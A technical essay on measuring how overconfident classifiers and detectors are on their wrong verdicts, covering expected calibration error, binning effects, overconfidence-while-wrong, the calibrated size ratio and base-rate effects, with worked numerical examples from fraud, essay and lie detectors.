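# Overconfidence on Wrong Verdicts as a Measure of Detector Reliability

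## What a detector reports and what it means for its confidence to be calibrated

A detector is a classifier that assigns each case to a class, which is its verdict, and reports a confidence, the probability it attaches to that verdict being right. Spam filters are detectors, and so are programs that label an essay as machine-written, a payment as fraudulent or a language model's statement as a lie. A bank may block a payment flagged as fraudulent at a confidence of 0.99 but pass it to a clerk at 0.70, so a wrong verdict at 0.99 tends to do more damage than one at 0.70. A detector is overconfident while wrong if it attaches high confidence to the verdicts it gets wrong. Measuring this requires a record of the detector's verdicts, their confidences and the true classes.

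### The record

Each line of the record holds a case (an essay, a payment, a statement), the verdict, the confidence *c* and the true label. The outcome is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The label usually arrives later from another source, such as a customer's complaint or a human annotator, and a mistake in it affects every score computed from the record.

A two-class detector normally produces a single probability *p*, such as the probability that a statement is deceptive. With a cutoff of 0.5, *p* = 0.97 gives the verdict "deceptive" with confidence 0.97, and *p* = 0.04 gives "honest" with confidence 0.96. Confidence in this sense lies between 0.5 and 1, but the literature is not consistent in its usage. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), which catalogues 82 metrics, writes *c* for the probability of class 1 in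 two-class problems, whichever verdict follows. The choice of definition can change a score substantially, as an example below shows.

### Where the confidence comes from

Most neural classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns raw scores for the classes into positive numbers that add up to one. The class with the largest number is the verdict, and that number is used as the confidence. With two classes, the softmax reduces to the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) of a single score *s*. The output always has the form of a probability, but the formula does not guarantee that verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

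A probe applies the same function to another model's internal activations. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained several kinds of probe to detect lies by language models. Their baseline averages the activations over a response into a vector *h* and outputs σ(w·h + b) as the probability of deception, where the weights *w* and offset *b* are learned. The verdict is "deceptive" if this probability is above 0.5.

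You can also ask a language model to state its confidence as a number. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11 models, mostly of the 2024–25 generation, on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. Their answers were often coarse. On one of the sets, GPT-4o gave only round numbers. The confidence that small models state can be much less informative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not the answer is right.

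The confidence a model states can differ from what a probe would find in the same model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies one direction in the activations that carries well-calibrated information about accuracy and another that corresponds to the stated confidence. The two are nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity below 0.04). Because one model can supply several confidence values, a record should note how each was obtained.

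*Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) uses two more sources of confidence, neither of which requires asking the model for a percentage. The first is the model's probability of "Yes" when a prompt asks about an answer, divided by the sum of its probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The second comes from having the model solve the problem afresh 8 or 16 times and recording whether each attempt matches the proposed answer. The share of matches can serve as a confidence, but with 8 attempts it can take only nine values, and a unanimous result counts as certainty.

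The share of checks passed has a similar defect at the top of its scale. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes a system that writes database queries and runs a series of automatic checks on each one. None of 140 queries known to be correct failed the checks. But 14 of the 86 answers that passed every check during development were wrong, as were 8 of 24 on a separate validation set. A calibrated confidence for answers that passed every check would therefore have been about 0.84 on the development set and 0.67 on the validation set, rather than 1. The validation figure is uncertain because it is based on only 24 answers.

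### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. A detector is calibrated if, of the verdicts it gives with confidence *c*, a share *c* are right. Discrimination is how well the confidences separate right verdicts from wrong ones, whatever their numerical values. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly drawn right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

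A detector can do well on any of these and badly on another. Here are four invented detectors with 100 verdicts each:

| Detector | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90, all at 0.90 | 10, all at 0.90 | good | perfect | none |
| Q | 90, all at 0.60 | 10, all at 0.55 | good | poor | perfect |
| R | 50, all at 0.50 | 50, all at 0.50 | poor | perfect | none |
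| S | 55, all at 0.95 | 45, all at 0.85 | poor | poor | perfect |

Detector R is no more accurate than a coin flip, but it is calibrated because its confidence matches that accuracy. Detector P shows an easier way to be calibrated, which is to report the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, for every verdict. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that such a constant confidence gives zero calibration error but cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

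Real models can also be about equally accurate but differ in calibration. One question set used by Michael and colleagues asks a model to guess a person's age at death and state the probability that the guess is within a given number of years of the truth. Claude Haiku 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar accuracy on it, at 53.0% and 53.8%, but Claude Haiku 3 stated an average probability of 79.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stated 53.4%. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer set of 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

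Discrimination lets a user set doubtful cases aside, while calibration lets them predict, without labels, how accurate the remaining verdicts will be. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* describes an image classifier that is right on 80% of one half of its images and 20% of the other half. Suppose it reports 0.9 on the easy half and 0.7 on the hard half. Both figures are too high, but keeping only verdicts above 0.8 still yields 80% accuracy, because the easy images are ranked above the hard ones. However, someone who wanted 80% accuracy and took the numbers at face value would keep every image, since the average confidence is 0.8, and would get only 50%.

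Papers on detectors mostly compute the AUROC over classes, as the chance that a deceptive case scores higher than an honest one. This is related to the separation of right verdicts from wrong ones, but it is a different quantity. By the class measure, the logistic probe of Moustafa and colleagues, applied at the same depth of the same model, reached 0.84 on lies in which the model misstates whether it is human or an AI, and 0.13 on lies in which it denies having hazardous knowledge. At 0.13, the probe usually gives a lie a lower probability of deception than an honest answer, which is much worse than chance.

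### Base rates, false alarms and misses

A false alarm is a flag on a harmless case, and a miss is a case the detector should have flagged but did not. The base rate is the share of all cases that belong to the class the detector looks for. How much to trust a flag depends heavily on the base rate.

*Who Wrote This?* (2026) calculates how often flags are right for a detector that flags 95% of machine-written essays and 5% of human ones. If 100 of 10,000 essays are machine-written, a base rate of 1%, the detector flags 95 of them and 495 of the 9,900 human essays, so only about 16% of its 590 flags are right. If half the essays were machine-written, 95% of its flags would be right. The detector's accuracy is 95% in both populations, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate in the first.

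Now suppose this detector gives every verdict a confidence of 0.95. Over all verdicts it is perfectly calibrated in both populations, because 95% of them are right. At the 1% base rate, though, that 95% is an average over flags, which are right 16% of the time, and "human" verdicts, which are right more than 99.9% of the time. Lane distinguishes confidence calibration, which covers only the class the detector chose, from class-wise calibration, which covers the probabilities for each class separately and would expose this problem. For any detector of rare things, it seems wise to compute calibration for flags alone as well.

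A detector with good discrimination can still raise mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with a class-based AUROC of 0.879. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was set to catch about 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. It also flagged harmless runs chosen to be hard more often than ordinary ones, at 38.7% compared with 11.8%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) finds that the share of interventions that are correct varies more than tenfold with the base rate while the AUROC stays the same. Since operators rarely know the base rate precisely, it recommends reporting that share over a plausible range of base rates.

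### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

Two hypothetical detectors, A and B, each give 1,000 verdicts and get 900 right. Each gives 500 verdicts at confidence 0.98 and 500 at 0.82, so its mean confidence is 0.90, equal to its accuracy. The detectors differ only in how their errors are split between the two confidence levels.

| Detector | Confidence | Verdicts | Wrong | Share right | Gap |
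|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 500 | 10 | 0.98 | 0 |
| A | 0.82 | 500 | 90 | 0.82 | 0 |
| B | 0.98 | 500 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.82 | 500 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of right verdicts against confidence. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence. Both of A's points are on the diagonal. B is right 90% of the time at both of its confidence levels, so it is overconfident in the half of its verdicts given at 0.98, where its point lies 0.08 below the diagonal, and underconfident in the half given at 0.82, where its point lies 0.08 above. Because B's error rate is the same at both levels, its confidence doesn't help separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Its AUROC for that task is 0.5, compared with 0.72 for A.

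The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. Divide the range of confidence into groups, called bins. In each bin *b*, find the number of verdicts n_b, their mean confidence conf(b) and the share of them that are right, acc(b). Take the absolute gap between the last two, weight it by the bin's share of all *n* verdicts, and add up:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

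The ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0 for A and 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.08 for B. It uses absolute values so that gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. Michael and colleagues also use a signed measure, mean confidence minus accuracy, which shows whether a detector is overconfident overall. For B it is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0, because the two gaps cancel. The weights in the ECE make it insensitive to confident errors that are rare.

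ECE depends on how *c* is defined, so two papers can report different values for the same detector. At the 1% base rate, the essay detector that attaches 0.95 to every verdict has an ECE of 0 if *c* is confidence in the verdict. If *c* is instead the probability that an essay is machine-written (0.95 for flagged essays, 0.05 for the others), and is compared with the share that really are machine-written, the ECE is about 0.09.

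### What bins and small samples do to the number

A and B use only two levels of confidence, so each level is a natural bin. Real detectors mostly spread their confidences over a continuous range, so someone has to choose the bins. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, note that there is no consensus on how many bins to use or where to put them. People usually use 10, 15 or 20 bins of either equal width or equal count.

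With ten bins of equal width between 0 and 1, B's two levels fall into different bins and its ECE is 0.08. With five, both levels fall into the bin from 0.8 to 1.0, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, and the same detector's ECE is 0. Given unlimited data, merging bins can lower the ECE but never raise it, because merging lets gaps of opposite sign cancel and creates no new ones. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which the label is a coin toss and the forecasts are 1/4 and 3/4. The true calibration error is 1/4, but a single bin gives an ECE of 0. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025), changing the number of bins reversed which predictor looked better calibrated.

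Using more bins doesn't help when data are scarce, because each bin then holds few verdicts and its accuracy varies by chance. The ECE takes absolute values, so chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. Suppose A is perfectly calibrated and gives 1,000 fresh verdicts, again half at each level. Chance alone will produce an ECE of about 0.009 on average, or about 0.03 with only 100 verdicts. These figures are for two bins, and spreading the same verdicts over fifteen would raise them. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model with confidences distributed like those of a real image classifier. With 200 cases and 15 equal-width bins, the estimate was routinely well above zero.

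In their simulations, detecting a miscalibration of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500, only gaps above 10 points could be detected reliably. These figures are only a guide, because the simulations used confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a version of the ECE that squares the gaps. B's miscalibration is much easier to detect, because 500 verdicts at 0.98 should contain about 10 errors and B has 50. Bins with equal numbers of cases consistently gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width, and Roelofs and colleagues improve the estimates further by adding bins only while accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next.

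The rule for this trade-off in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) is to use the finest bins that still leave the test enough power. The paper's ECE applies to forecasts of a continuous quantity rather than class verdicts, but the mechanism is the same. In its example, the miscalibration oscillates 50 times across the range, and the true error is about 0.127. A few wide bins average out the oscillation, while a very large number of bins hides it in noise. With 5,000 cases and the paper's target for the test's total error, the maximum is 303 bins.

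Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a result that when confidences are continuous, no estimator of the squared ECE is accurate for every possible detector, whatever bins it uses and however many cases it has. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 verdicts with confidences all very near 0.7 and no two the same. Perhaps each verdict had a 70% chance of being right, in which case the squared error is about 0. Or perhaps seven in ten of these confidence values always go with right verdicts and the rest always with wrong ones, in which case it is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Each value appears only once, so both situations produce the same kind of data, and any estimate must be off by at least 0.105 in one of them.

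The second situation is far-fetched, and ruling it out makes estimation possible. Chatterjee and Barber's own measure, which needs no bins, does this by relying on verdicts with similar confidence. It sorts the verdicts by confidence, takes outcome minus confidence for each, multiplies each difference by the next one in line and averages the products. For a calibrated detector, the products average to zero. Where confidence is too high, neighbouring differences tend to be negative together, so their products tend to be positive. On average, the result never exceeds the true squared ECE, and it falls only slightly short unless calibration varies sharply between nearby confidences.

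### Groups of verdicts and single cases

Calibration is a property of all the verdicts that share a confidence, so it means almost nothing for a single verdict. As Lane points out, a single verdict at confidence 0.7 has an error of either 0.3 or 0.7, and only a confidence of 0 or 1 could match its outcome exactly.

The group can also mix verdicts on different kinds of writers. A's 500 verdicts at 0.98 might consist of 450 on essays by native speakers, all correct, and 50 on essays by people writing in a second language, 10 of them wrong. A is then right on 98% of the whole group, which matches its stated confidence, but on only 80% of the essays by second-language writers. The reliability diagram doesn't show this difference. Splitting the record by kind of writer would show it, if that information was recorded.

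Calibration also doesn't automatically carry over to another population. If A moves from a school where half the essays are machine-written to one where hardly any are, the share of its flags that are right will fall, as in the essay example, while the confidences it reports stay the same. The ICLR Blogposts essay lists keeping a model calibrated under such shifts as an open problem.

A calibrated detector is still expected to make some confident errors. At a confidence of 0.98, about 2% of verdicts should be wrong, which matches A's 10 errors in 500 verdicts. If all 500 had been right, A would have been slightly underconfident at that level. Even so, anyone affected by one of the 10 errors received a wrong verdict with a reported confidence of 0.98.

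## Measuring confidence on the wrong verdicts

Overconfidence while wrong is a detector's mean confidence on the verdicts it got wrong. To compute it, take the lines of the record where verdict and label disagree and average their confidences:

$$o = \frac{1}{n_{\text{wrong}}} \sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} c_i$$

Detectors A and B each made 100 errors in 1,000 verdicts. A made 10 of its errors at 0.98 confidence and 90 at 0.82, so its overconfidence while wrong, *o*, is (10 × 0.98 + 90 × 0.82)/100 = 0.836. B made 50 at each level, so its *o* is 0.90. The two values look close partly because both detectors report only 0.82 or 0.98, and *o* must lie between those numbers.

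### Origin in active learning

The measure comes from robotics. Mund, Triebel and Cremers (2015), in *Active Online Confidence Boosting for Efficient Object Classification*, worked on active learning, in which a classifier requests the true label from a person only when its confidence is low, then retrains on the answers. Such a classifier never requests the labels that would correct its confident errors, so the paper defines overconfidence as average confidence on wrong verdicts. Underconfidence is average uncertainty (one minus confidence) on right verdicts, and too much of it causes unnecessary label requests. Triebel, Grimmett and Posner had earlier used a correlation coefficient for a similar purpose in *Confidence Boosting*, but Mund and colleagues found that it works only when right and wrong verdicts are about equally common.

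They defined confidence as one minus an uncertainty score, rather than as the probability of the chosen class. The uncertainty score was either the entropy of the class probabilities, scaled to run from 0 to 1, or the second-largest probability divided by the largest. With the entropy version, a two-class probability of 0.98 becomes a confidence of 0.86, and 0.82 becomes 0.32. A would then score 0.37 and B 0.59, so values of *o* from two papers are comparable only if both define confidence the same way.

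### The link to calibration error

Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, applied the same two definitions to the probability of the chosen class and proved a theorem that ties them to the ECE. Let *u* be the mean of 1 − *c* over the right verdicts, and let P(wrong) and P(right) be the shares of wrong and right verdicts. Then

$$\bigl|\,o\,P(\text{wrong}) - u\,P(\text{right})\,\bigr| \le \mathrm{ECE}$$

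The mean confidence over all verdicts is o·P(wrong) + (1 − u)·P(right). Subtracting the accuracy, P(right), leaves o·P(wrong) − u·P(right), so the left side of the theorem is the overall gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Gaps of opposite sign can cancel in this overall gap but not in the ECE, so the ECE can't be smaller.

A perfectly calibrated detector has an ECE of 0, so its *o*/*u* must equal the odds of a right verdict. A mismatch therefore proves that a detector is miscalibrated. A has a *u* of 0.0929 and an *o*/*u* of 9, which matches its 900 right verdicts to 100 wrong ones. But a miscalibrated detector can also match its odds, as B does with a *u* of 0.10, an *o*/*u* of 9 and an ECE of 0.08.

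### What counts as a high value

Some confidence on errors is unavoidable. Wenger and colleagues give the example of cases where one class is correct 75% of the time and nothing in the data could improve the prediction. A classifier with a confidence of 0.75 on these cases has an overconfidence of 0.75 and an underconfidence of 0.25. Raising its confidence to 0.90 changes these to 0.90 and 0.10. In such cases, lowering one always raises the other.

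The raw value therefore needs a reference, and the definition of calibration supplies one. If a detector is calibrated, a verdict with confidence *c* is wrong with probability 1 − *c*. Its overconfidence while wrong should then be close to

$$o_{\text{ref}} = \frac{\sum_i c_i(1-c_i)}{\sum_i (1-c_i)}$$

where the sums run over all verdicts, right and wrong, so no labels are necessary. A and B report the same confidences, so the reference is 0.836 for both. A matches it exactly, and B is 0.064 above it.

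Without the reference, the comparison can be badly misleading. Detector P from the earlier table, calibrated at a constant 0.90, has the same *o* as B. A calibrated detector that gave every verdict 0.99 would have an *o* of 0.99 and look worse than both, even though it would make a tenth as many errors as P.

The raw value is also easy to lower without changing any verdicts. If A reported a confidence of 0.5 for every verdict, *o* would fall from 0.836 to 0.5, the lowest value possible with two classes. Its *u* would rise from 0.09 to 0.5 and its ECE from 0 to 0.40, so anyone who reads the three numbers together would notice. But a developer who selects or trains detectors on *o* alone rewards this hedging. Removing the incentive requires a proper scoring rule, whose expected value is best when the detector reports its true probability.

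### Counting confident errors and binning them

The confident-error rate is easier to explain to a user. Choose a level τ, such as 0.95, and compute the share of verdicts at or above it that are wrong:

$$\text{confident-error rate} = \frac{\#\{\text{wrong verdicts with } c \ge \tau\}}{\#\{\text{verdicts with } c \ge \tau\}}$$

For A, the rate is 10/500 = 2%, as expected if its 0.98 confidence is calibrated, and for B it is 50/500 = 10%. Dividing by all 1,000 verdicts would give 1% and 5%, so a report of the rate should state the denominator.

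The result depends heavily on τ. At τ = 0.80 every verdict qualifies, and A and B both have a rate of 10%. The rate also doesn't reflect how far an error's confidence is above τ, so a wrong verdict at 0.99999 counts the same as one at 0.96.

The binned overconfidence error avoids choosing a level. Cao and Luo (2024), in *Calibration of Deep Learning Classification Models in fNIRS*, take it from an earlier paper. It uses the same bins as the ECE but counts only those where confidence exceeds accuracy, and multiplies each gap by the bin's confidence:

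$$\mathrm{OE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\mathrm{conf}(b)\,\max\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(b)-\mathrm{acc}(b),\,0\bigr)$$

A scores 0. B scores 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.08 = 0.039, all of it from the verdicts at 0.98. Cao and Luo describe the penalty on overconfident bins as significant, but with two classes the extra factor ranges only from 0.5 to 1. A gap of 0.08 adds only 20% more to the score at a confidence of 0.98 than at 0.82.

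The measure responds to a correction for overconfidence. Cao and Luo tested networks that classify brain activity from near-infrared light. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant before the softmax, reduced one network's overconfidence error from 0.06 to 0.00 and its ECE from 0.07 to 0.02. Like the ECE, the overconfidence error depends on the bins, and B's would be 0 if both of its levels fell into one bin.

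### Splitting the calibration error by direction

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, divide the calibration error exactly into an overconfident part and an underconfident part:

$$\mathrm{CE}^{+} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(c - q(c),\,0)\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{CE}^{-} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(q(c) - c,\,0)\bigr]$$

Here *q*(*c*) is the true chance that a verdict with confidence *c* is right. The two parts add up to the calibration error. If we take the shares in the record as the true chances, both parts are 0 for A, and each is 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04 for B. B's overall gap is 0, but the split shows equal overconfidence and underconfidence.

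In a real record nobody knows *q*(*c*), so Berta and colleagues estimate the parts without bins. They divide the record into five portions and use four to fit a recalibration function, which predicts from the reported confidence how likely a verdict is to be right. On the remaining portion they use this function only to decide whether each confidence is too high or too low. For the "too high" verdicts they add up confidence minus outcome and divide by the number of all verdicts in the portion. For the "too low" verdicts they do the same with the sign reversed. They repeat this with each portion held out in turn and average the results. In B's record, a good recalibration function would put all 500 verdicts at 0.98 on the "too high" side. Their confidences add up to 490 and 450 of them are right, so the difference is 40, which divided by all 1,000 verdicts gives 0.04.

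Because the function only has to pick the correct side, a crude one is often good enough. It is also tested only on labels that were not used to fit it, so on average the estimate cannot exceed the true error. The paper sets negative estimates to zero, which can raise the average slightly. In a benchmark built from 176 two-class classifiers, with new labels drawn from known probabilities, the method typically recovered 84% of the total calibration error.

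There is less evidence that the method splits the error correctly, and it comes from synthetic data. The method found no underconfidence in a model that was overconfident throughout, and it divided the error of a mixed model evenly between overconfidence and underconfidence, as it should have.

The split counts a 5-point gap equally at every confidence level. At a confidence of 0.55, this gap means that 50% of verdicts are wrong instead of 45%. At 0.95, it means that 10% are wrong instead of 5%, twice as many errors as the user has reason to expect.

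### The calibrated size ratio

Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, argue that a gap should count in proportion to 1 − *c*, the error rate that the confidence implies. Their calibrated size ratio (CSR) is

$$\mathrm{CSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} \frac{1}{1-c_i}$$

A calibrated detector makes, on average, one error in every 1/(1 − c) verdicts at confidence *c*. The formula counts each error as that many verdicts: 50 for an error at 0.98 and about 5.6 for an error at 0.82. A's errors count as 10 × 50 + 90 × 5.56 = 1,000 verdicts, and dividing by its 1,000 actual verdicts gives a CSR of 1.0. B's errors count as 50 × 50 + 50 × 5.56 = 2,778 verdicts, which gives a CSR of 2.78. A calibrated detector would need about 2.78 times as many verdicts as B to produce the same errors.

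CSR has an expected value of 1 under calibration because a share 1 − *c* of the verdicts at confidence *c* are wrong and each counts 1/(1 − c). Chance moves it away from 1, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_{\mathrm{CSR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{c_i}{1-c_i}}$$

This sum covers right verdicts as well as wrong ones. It gives 0.164 for both detectors, so B is about 10.9 standard deviations above 1. Martin-Maroto and colleagues convert this distance into a "risk probability" using a normal curve. The name is misleading because the number is one minus a p-value. It is approximately the chance that a calibrated detector would have had a lower CSR, not the probability that this detector is overconfident.

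The same paper connects CSR to overconfidence while wrong:

$$\mathrm{CSR} \ge \frac{1-\text{accuracy}}{1-o}$$

If a detector's mean confidence on its errors exceeds its accuracy, its CSR must be above 1, but CSR can also be above 1 when that condition isn't met. B's *o* equals its accuracy, so the bound is 1.0, while its actual CSR is 2.78. The two differ because CSR gives extra weight to the most confident errors, while the bound depends on the average confidence of all the errors.

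A CSR of 1 doesn't guarantee calibration either, because underconfidence at one level can offset overconfidence at another. Suppose a detector gives 500 verdicts at 0.98 confidence, 15 of them wrong, and 500 at 0.82 confidence, 45 of them wrong. Its CSR is (750 + 250)/1,000 = 1.0, but it is slightly overconfident on the first group, where it is right 97% of the time, and underconfident on the second, where it is right 91% of the time.

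CSR does not measure discrimination either, since detector P also scores 1. To measure it, Martin-Maroto and colleagues add confidence-weighted accuracy, the share of a detector's total confidence that falls on right verdicts. It is 0.907 for A and 0.90 for B.

### A small ECE with an unlimited CSR

Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that a detector with at least one error among *n* verdicts can have an ECE below 1/*n* and an arbitrarily large CSR. They set one wrong verdict aside and give the others confidences that match the accuracy in every bin, so these add nothing to the ECE. (Where this would require a confidence of exactly 1, they use a value very slightly below it.) They then give the wrong verdict they set aside a confidence of 1 − δ. It adds (1 − δ)/*n* to the ECE, which is less than 1/*n*, and 1/(*n*δ) to the CSR, which grows without limit as δ shrinks.

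You can see the effect by changing a single line of A's record. Take one of its ten errors at 0.98 and raise the confidence to 0.99999:

| Measure | A | B | A with one error at 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, two bins | 0 | 0.08 | 0.00002 |
| Overconfidence while wrong | 0.836 | 0.90 | 0.836 |
| Confident-error rate at 0.95 or above | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Binned overconfidence error | 0 | 0.039 | 0.00002 |
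| CSR | 1.0 | 2.78 | 101 |

Even if the altered verdict had its own bin, the ECE would be only about 0.002. CSR is the only measure in the table that changes greatly, because an error at 0.99999 confidence counts as 100,000 verdicts.

Whether that is good depends on how literally users take the detector's highest confidences. If a bank transfers money automatically when confidence reaches 0.99999, a single such error in 1,000 verdicts is alarming. But the jump from 1 to 101 rests on one case, and a mistaken label would produce the same jump, so I would want someone to check the label before acting on the result. The standard deviation is not much help in judging how rare the jump is. It puts the altered detector about 280 standard deviations above 1, which would be far rarer on a normal curve than the actual chance of 1 in 100,000 that a calibrated detector would get that verdict wrong.

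A wrong verdict at a confidence of exactly 1 makes CSR infinite. Martin-Maroto and colleagues require every confidence to be below 1 and mention capping as a remedy, but leave a full analysis of capping to later work.

### How CSR performed in tests

Martin-Maroto and colleagues first tested CSR on synthetic detectors that were calibrated by construction, so any alarm was false. They used ten distributions of confidence and three sample sizes, with 100 repetitions of each combination. In 293 of the 3,000 runs (9.8%), CSR exceeded 1 by more than one standard deviation, compared with the 15.9% predicted by a normal curve. At three standard deviations, the prediction is 0.13%, but the observed rate was 0.7% with samples of 100 verdicts and 0.3% with the largest samples. False three-sigma alarms on small records are therefore uncommon, but about five times as frequent as the theory predicts.

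They then simulated overconfident detectors. When verdicts at confidence *c* were right only half as often as stated, CSR exceeded the three-sigma line in nearly every run, even with the distribution that gave the weakest signal. In a milder form of overconfidence, verdicts at *c* were right with probability 1 − √(1 − c), which is 86% for a confidence of 0.98. This form was harder to detect, and with confidences bunched at the two ends of the scale, only 30% of runs exceeded the three-sigma line. The paper's claim of near-perfect sensitivity is too strong for that case. Confidences very close to 1 also enlarge the standard deviation. It averaged 12.6 for one calibrated distribution, so a CSR of 10 would have been unremarkable there.

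The tests on real data used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, trained on fifteen datasets. They compared its raw confidences with two standard corrections, each fitted on separate data. Platt scaling passes the scores through a logistic curve, while isotonic regression passes them through a rising step function that follows the observed frequencies.

| Confidences | Mean CSR | Datasets more than 1σ above 1 | Datasets more than 3σ above 1 |
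|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.12 | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Isotonic regression | 326,167 | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Platt scaling | 0.90 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Isotonic regression did so badly because of its end steps. If the top step contains only one class in the data used for fitting, the method assigns that class a probability of exactly 1, and a single later error in that step makes CSR extremely large. The number of datasets flagged is more informative than the mean, because the size of the mean probably reflects how close to 1 the confidences could get. The three datasets flagged after Platt scaling are weak evidence of overconfidence, since one or two of fifteen would pass the one-sigma threshold by chance.

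The result for isotonic regression contrasts with that of Wenger and colleagues, whose two-class experiments also included XGBoost. They found that isotonic regression had a particularly low ECE on one of two datasets. The two studies used different data, but a developer who chose a correction by ECE alone could well pick the one that produces the most extreme errors.

CSR also assumes that the recorded confidences do not come from a correction fitted on the same labels, and its result applies only to cases like those in the record.

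### Flags and clearances need separate figures

Figures for all verdicts together can hide severe overconfidence in the flags, as with the essay detector at a low base rate. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. It flags 200 with a confidence of 0.95, and 90 of those are fraudulent. It clears the other 9,800 with a confidence of 0.98, and 9,790 of those are legitimate. Only 45% of its flags are correct, so its confidence in them is 50 percentage points too high.

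| Measure | All verdicts | Flags only |
|---|---|---|
| Share right | 98.8% | 45% |
| Mean confidence | 97.9% | 95% |
| ECE | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Overconfidence while wrong (reference value) | 0.953 (0.979) | 0.95 (0.95) |
| Confident-error rate at 0.95 or above | 1.2% | 55% |
| CSR | 0.27 | 11 |

Over all verdicts, the detector looks slightly underconfident because it issues so many clearances. At a confidence of 0.98, 9,800 clearances should include 196 errors, but only 10 are wrong. In the pooled CSR, these extra correct clearances outweigh the 110 false alarms. For the flags alone, CSR is 11, about 32 standard deviations above 1.

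Overconfidence while wrong (*o*) fails in both columns. Every flag has the same confidence, so the mean confidence of the wrong flags is 0.95 however many there are. *o* measures how confident the errors are, not how frequent they are, so it always needs to be reported with the error rate.

Measures designed for several classes don't necessarily solve this. Cao and Luo also list the static calibration error, which computes the gaps separately for each class's probability and averages them over the classes. With two classes, the gaps for "fraudulent" mirror those for "harmless", and the result is again 0.03 because flags still make up only 2% of the cases. The confusion matrix in *Beyond ECE* is closer to what is needed because it adds up confidence separately for each type of error, which here gives 104.5 for false alarms and 9.8 for misses. The simplest remedy is to compute every measure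 twice, once for flags and once for clearances.

### When errors are few

*o* depends only on the errors, and splitting the record leaves fewer of them in each part, so each error affects *o* more. A detector with three errors, made with confidences of 0.82, 0.82 and 0.98, has an *o* of 0.873. A fourth error at 0.98 raises it to 0.90. If there are no errors, *o* is undefined.

An interval shows this uncertainty. One way to compute it is the bootstrap, which draws a new set of errors at random from the observed ones, with repetition allowed, and takes the mean. It repeats this many times and keeps the middle 95% of the means. With 100 errors each, the interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.85 for A and from 0.88 to 0.92 for B, so the detectors clearly differ. If each had made only 10 errors, in the same proportions, the intervals would overlap, at 0.82 to 0.87 for A and 0.85 to 0.95 for B.

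The bootstrap understates uncertainty when all the errors have the same confidence. The payment detector's 10 misses are all at 0.98, so every resample has a mean of 0.98 and the interval has zero width, even though the next miss might have a different confidence.

An interval designed for proportions is better for the confident-error rate. Using Wilson's method, a standard choice, A's 10 errors in 500 verdicts at 0.98 give a 95% interval of 1.1% to 3.6%, and B's 50 errors in 500 give 7.7% to 12.9%. With only 50 verdicts at that level, the interval would be 0.4% to 10.5% for 1 error and 4.3% to 21.4% for 5. Even if all *n* verdicts at a given level were right, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, so it takes roughly 150 verdicts at 0.98 without an error to show that the rate is no worse than the implied 2%.

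## Scoring rules that charge more for confident errors

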